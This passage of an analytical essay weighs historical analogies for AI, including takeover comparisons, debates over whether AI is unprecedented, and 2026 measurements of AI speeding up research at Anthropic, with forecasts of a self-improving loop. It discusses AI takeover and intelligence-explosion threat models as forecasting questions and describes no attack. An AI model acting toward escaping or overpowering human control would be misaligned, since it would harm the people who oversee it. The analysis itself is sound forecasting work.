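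Tooze's account of people's motives fits only some of the comparisons in the AI debate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers several that are meant to frighten in his April 2025 essay *Questions about the Future of AI*. He mentions Cortés and the British East India Company, which took over a subcontinent of 150 million people with a few thousand officers. He wonders whether people facing an AI takeover would be like a deer that grazes peacefully while a hunter watches it through a rifle scope. He also gives a comforting comparison, pointing out that chief executives stay in charge of companies whose employees are often cleverer than they are and sometimes dislike them.

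Frightening analogies are easy to find, and Miller lists thirteen patterns of disaster. Tooze claims only that analogies console "more often than not", and his examples come mostly from politics. For AI, it would be more accurate to say that people often know which conclusion they want before they choose a precedent. Choosing a comparison for that reason doesn't make it wrong. Someone might choose electricity because slow change is reassuring, and still be right that companies will need decades to reorganise.

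People can also have motives for claiming that something is new. The historian Timothy Burke, in *The News*, notes that many great ruptures, such as the Industrial Revolution, got their names only afterward. He thinks those who already proclaim generative AI a rupture are trying to attract capital, power and reputation by presenting themselves as its rightful heirs. An investor who believes that AI is unlike anything before it may pay more for a share in it, so rejecting every precedent isn't necessarily the more honest choice.

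Iskander Rehman takes a middle position in Engelsberg Ideas' *Making sense of the AI revolution*. He thinks analogies should suggest new possibilities rather than "dictate clear probabilities", and that historians are also useful when they identify how the present differs from the past. Tooze's essay supports this view despite its title, since he found the difference in funding by comparing AI with the Manhattan Project. He also ends by comparing the AI race to a mixture of the films *Dr Strangelove*, *Wall Street* and *The Big Short*.

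### "But AI is different"

The unsigned essay *But AI is Different* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint. It describes a recurring exchange in which a sceptic cites history and a believer in AI risk replies that AI is different. When the sceptic says that people have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, the believer replies that slaves had human goals and limited power. The sceptic also says that companies still pay programmers instead of spending that money on computing power, so AI isn't improving itself yet, and the believer replies that a more capable system would overcome whatever is holding it back.

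According to the essay, believers place superintelligence outside every reference class and assume that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle. They also describe the system so loosely that it can differ from past cases in whatever way their argument needs. As a result, neither base rates nor the behaviour of present systems can count against their view. According to the essay, this is why well-informed people can put the risk from AI at 1% or at 50%.

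The charge is fair against anyone who says that a clever enough system would find a way but can't name an obstacle that would stop it. Vinge came close to this in 1983. According to Fisher and Severini, he wrote that the technical processes leading to the singularity could not yet be predicted but were "not important". By 1993 he had given a range of dates and described what failure would look like, so his forecast could be refuted.

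Many claims that AI is different can also be tested against evidence. For example, the claim that AI could do without people can be checked against what robots can build and repair. A forecaster who says that AI is different should name what the difference changes and what observation would prove the claim wrong. Sceptics need to meet the same standard. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, and dismisses every case of rapid adoption as superficial, has made their view impossible to refute.

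The gap between 1% and 50% may mean only that people started far apart and that the evidence so far has been weak, not that anyone's belief is immovable. Suppose two people start from those figures and then see evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real. The first should move from 1% to 9%, and the second from 50% to 91%. Both have responded correctly, though they still disagree.

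### The causes of past events

*But AI is Different* also supports its case with a long quotation from Patel's 2025 essay. Patel had been reading *The House of Government*, a history of Russian revolutionaries who argued about whether to speak for the working class or for the whole people, and whether Russia would follow universal laws of development or its own path. Patel thinks that none of them anticipated the things that mattered far more for economic development, including dispersed knowledge and entrepreneurial innovation. He wonders whether people who debate AI are also asking the wrong questions. He asks how far anyone should be swayed by the latest compelling story if a clever person can still think of a new consideration that changes the conclusion.

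Another argument, which is not in Patel's essay, follows the quotation. Even with full archives, people can't agree on the causes of past events, such as what ended slavery or how much the internet added to economic output. Predictions of an unprecedented system, based on argument alone, should therefore be even less reliable.

An event can be easier to predict than to explain. If six people push a car down a slope, anyone can predict that it will roll, but the six may never agree on how much each push contributed. Similarly, someone in 1995 could have correctly predicted that internet use would spread, although economists still disagree about how much it added to output.

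The argument is stronger against predictions that depend on a disputed cause, including many based on historical analogies. A sceptic who says that people can control AI because they controlled slaves needs to know how slaveholders kept control and why they eventually lost it. If historians can't agree on what ended slavery, the sceptic's comparison is as doubtful as the believer's theory. Patel's worry about asking the wrong questions also applies to both sides.

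### The burden of proof

Fisher and Severini place the burden of proof on people who expect AI to transform society. To believe that human-level AI is on the horizon, they argue, someone has to settle three questions that science can't answer:

1. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could people recognise it?
2. How far back should a forecaster look for patterns that will continue?
3. Will technological progress accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate?

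Anyone who calls the transformation inevitable has to be certain of all three answers, and Fisher and Severini think such certainty requires something closer to faith than science.

They are right about certainty, but someone who thinks a transformation is only likely or possible has much less to prove. If each of the three answers had an 80% chance of being favourable, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be 51%. The first question also matters less than it seems, because an AI system that designs better AI systems would drive the feedback loop whether or not philosophers agreed that it was intelligent. Measurement can partly answer the third question, at least for AI research over the next few years.

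Sceptics also have a burden of proof because, as Fisher and Severini acknowledge, any position on the future of AI must answer the same three questions, at least implicitly. How much evidence a forecast needs also depends on how someone wants to use it. A homeowner doesn't need to show that a fire is likely before buying a smoke alarm, but would want much better evidence before moving out.

One reader of *But AI is Different* defends conceptual argument, meaning reasoning about how something would work without a record of it happening. The reader accepts that the history of technology is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but finds it dubious to conclude that AI can't automate all mental work because electricity, television and the internet didn't, since AI has a much clearer way of doing so. The reader also sees no good alternative to conceptual argument for judging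 whether humans could lose power over their future.

This is a good reply, but it has limits. Conceptual arguments can show what conditions would make progress accelerate, but we need measurements to know whether those conditions hold. It is also easy to make a convincing argument that leaves out the most important factor, as Patel's revolutionaries did.

### Reassurance and alarm without precedents

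Another comment on the essay, posted under the name Luci by an account that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent, points out that putting an unprecedented system into a reference class takes as much justification as taking it out of one. If we know too little to say that AI differs from every past technology in the ways that matter, the essay's reasoning also prevents us from saying that it resembles them.

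Someone who rejects all precedents cannot cite the slow spread of electricity as a reason to expect gradual change, or the fall of the Aztec empire as a reason to expect a takeover. Vinge could not use the rise of humankind as a precedent either. A confident forecast of either outcome would need other evidence, such as measurements of AI research or tests of how AI systems behave.

Losing this support doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely. A 50% chance is a specific estimate that needs a reason, just as 1% or 99% would.

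The comment concludes that wide uncertainty favours caution, because the possible losses are much larger than the gains. This argument is persuasive for precautions that take little effort, such as Ord's proposal that AI companies report their generation times, but less decisive for a halt to AI development, which would delay any benefits and might not hold. Vinge thought that laws against such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first. That is a prediction about how governments and companies behave under competition, and the evidence for it comes from history.

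## Which analogies fit measured AI progress so far

Researchers now measure how fast AI systems improve, how much of AI research those systems do, and how much customers pay for them. These measurements can count against an analogy if they differ from what it predicts, but they can't show that history will repeat itself. The table shows roughly what we would expect to see under four of the analogies.

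| Comparison | Progress in AI capability | Adoption and output |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and steam | Gradual, with people doing most of the research | Decades before large effects |
| World output as one smooth curve | Faster each year, as AI adds to the research workforce | Growth rises steadily as AI replaces workers |
| Nuclear weapons, or humans and chimpanzees | One developer leaps far ahead of the trend and of its rivals | Little warning beforehand |
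| Hanson's next growth mode | Cheap AI matches people at most mental work | A small sector grows extremely fast, then the whole economy does |

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

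The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

The true figure could be quite different. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index tests tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

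Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment for the work, which makes its judgement more credible than Anthropic's, but readers still have to trust it.

### A jump or a steeper slope

A single jump can look like a lasting speedup. Suppose a company's score rises by 10 points a year, then one model scores 5 points above the trend. The score rises by 15 points that year, 50% faster than before, but by only 10 the next year.

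In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the models Anthropic has released could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue to improve at the faster rate. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. This favours a steeper slope over a single jump, though the evidence covers only a few models and a few months.

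There is also little sign that one developer is leaving the rest behind. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4 when it included every developer's models. That could mean Anthropic is pulling ahead, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 167, on the original index, which Epoch AI publishes. GPT-5 had scored 150 thirteen months earlier. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the period since September 2024. Progress among the best released models has therefore sped up very little, if at all. A developer could still have a large lead in models it hasn't released.

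METR's other well-known measurement, the task horizon, has become less useful for separating these possibilities. A model's horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has the horizon doubling about every four months. But METR said in May 2026 that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that length, so an acceleration beyond it would be hard to see.

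Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, but only a half to a third as long on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. A model with an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks could therefore manage four working weeks of easily checked programming, but only three or four hours of a company's ordinary work.

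### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The 80% estimate matters more to the choice of analogy than the doubling does, because people could also double the pace of research with a run of good ideas.

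Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures show AI doing much more of their work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code Anthropic adds to its software. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI "leads" rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday.

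These figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. A discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa describes a team that can test more product ideas because code has become easier to produce, but finds good ones about as often as before. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right about their own work, the company as a whole sped up only about twofold. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

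People also slow the systems down. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for a person. A faster model could shorten such a session by at most about a fifth, but removing the wait would make it about five times as fast. The gain for the whole company would be smaller, since one person can run several sessions at once. Still, this is the problem factory owners had when they bought electric motors but kept the belts.

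### Evidence for and against a self-sustaining loop

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in its private report, which gave a central estimate just below twofold and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

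The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters for a company's safety policy but hardly affects which analogy fits. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, the pace could double entirely because of a higher k, in which case research would be twice as fast and stay that way. An explosion requires r, the strength of the feedback, to exceed 1, and a single doubling can't show that it does.

Several findings suggest that the loop can't yet sustain itself. METR's interviewees said that AI mostly helps researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view by saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In September, Chan and colleagues judged that AI's effect on research productivity was still below the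 level required for an explosion.

But Chan and colleagues thought newer systems were probably approaching that level. METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more, and no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in its conclusion about bottlenecks, having changed its mind several times during the assessment.

The most important unknown is how much computing power experiments will need. According to the limited data that Chan and colleagues review, better software alone probably can't produce an intelligence explosion if researchers have to run bigger experiments as their largest models grow. This limit is much weaker if small experiments continue to predict what will work in large models. Companies know a good deal about which is true but have published little of it.

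### The AI Futures Project changes its forecast again

METR's findings changed some forecasts within days. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. All of these forecasters, who work with the AI Futures Project, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

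Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends, date the superhuman researcher to between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up. The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself.

The forecasts have also moved back and forth. The group's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research in 2027. By the end of 2025 the group expected the main milestones to come later, and its leader, Kokotajlo, said "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April 2026 he moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was below 4% even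 in the group's most aggressive model.

Either that model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and either would be a good reason for wide uncertainty about dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Analogies are poor at predicting when an explosion will begin, but detailed models of AI progress have not been reliable either.

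### Revenue and the wider economy

Revenue is a rough guide to adoption. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. The doubling time fell from seven months in 2024 to four months by 2026.

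Todd points out that this apparently smooth acceleration doesn't require either of the two main companies to have sped up. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total, the total grows faster. Hanson's model of world output works the same way.

Hanson expected the next growth mode to appear first in a small, fast-growing sector. AI is a candidate based on its revenue growth, although a four-month doubling time is far longer than the roughly two weeks his preferred model predicts. This growth is weak evidence of a new mode, because successful new products often grow this fast from a small base. A new growth mode would have to show up in total output, and revenue at a few companies can't establish that.

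Revenue shows only that customers are buying AI, and a business can pay for it for years before reorganising enough to benefit. Chan and colleagues note that AI models that do well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive at real work. Rapid gains in capability alongside slow gains in the economy would fit both the history of electricity and the early stages of an intelligence explosion inside AI companies.

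At present, a smooth acceleration best fits the measurements from Anthropic, while the electricity analogy fits what is known about the rest of the economy. The measurements are only weak evidence against gradual invention at Anthropic, because the low end of METR's range is close to no change. They also provide little evidence of a sudden leap by one developer.

### Observations that would favour one analogy

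The next few measurements of AI's contribution could be very informative. In one version of their model, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November. The extra speed due to AI would then have risen from 20% to 70% in six months. There are at least three ways it could continue:

| Pattern after November 2026 | Speed-up due to AI in May 2027 |
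|---|---|
| The gain was a one-off | 1.7-fold |
| AI adds another 50 percentage points | 2.2-fold |
| The extra speed grows another 3.5 times | 3.5-fold |

The last row would favour a strengthening loop. The first would favour comparisons with ordinary research tools, which speed up work but not by more each year. The middle row would fit either. Measurements as uncertain as METR's would barely distinguish neighbouring rows, so several rounds of measurement would be needed.

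The evidence for a feedback loop would be stronger if progress kept accelerating while a company's computing power and staff stayed constant. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration so far, but Anthropic's training compute was still growing. If progress slowed as soon as that growth stopped, AI would look more like a useful tool whose benefits depend on continued investment.

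A shorter generation time would also point towards runaway growth. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. Those dates don't give the generation time, because work on each model may have started before the previous one could help. To measure it, companies would have to report how much each model contributed to the next and how long that took.

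A leap by one developer would appear as a growing gap between its best internal model and those of its rivals. Outsiders can measure that gap only if several companies give evaluators the access that Anthropic gave METR. A new growth mode should be visible to everyone. If AI revenue were a thousandth of world output and grew eightfold a year, it would equal about half of today's output after three years. Unless revenue growth slowed sharply before then, AI would have to displace much of the existing economy or make the whole economy grow far faster than it ever has.
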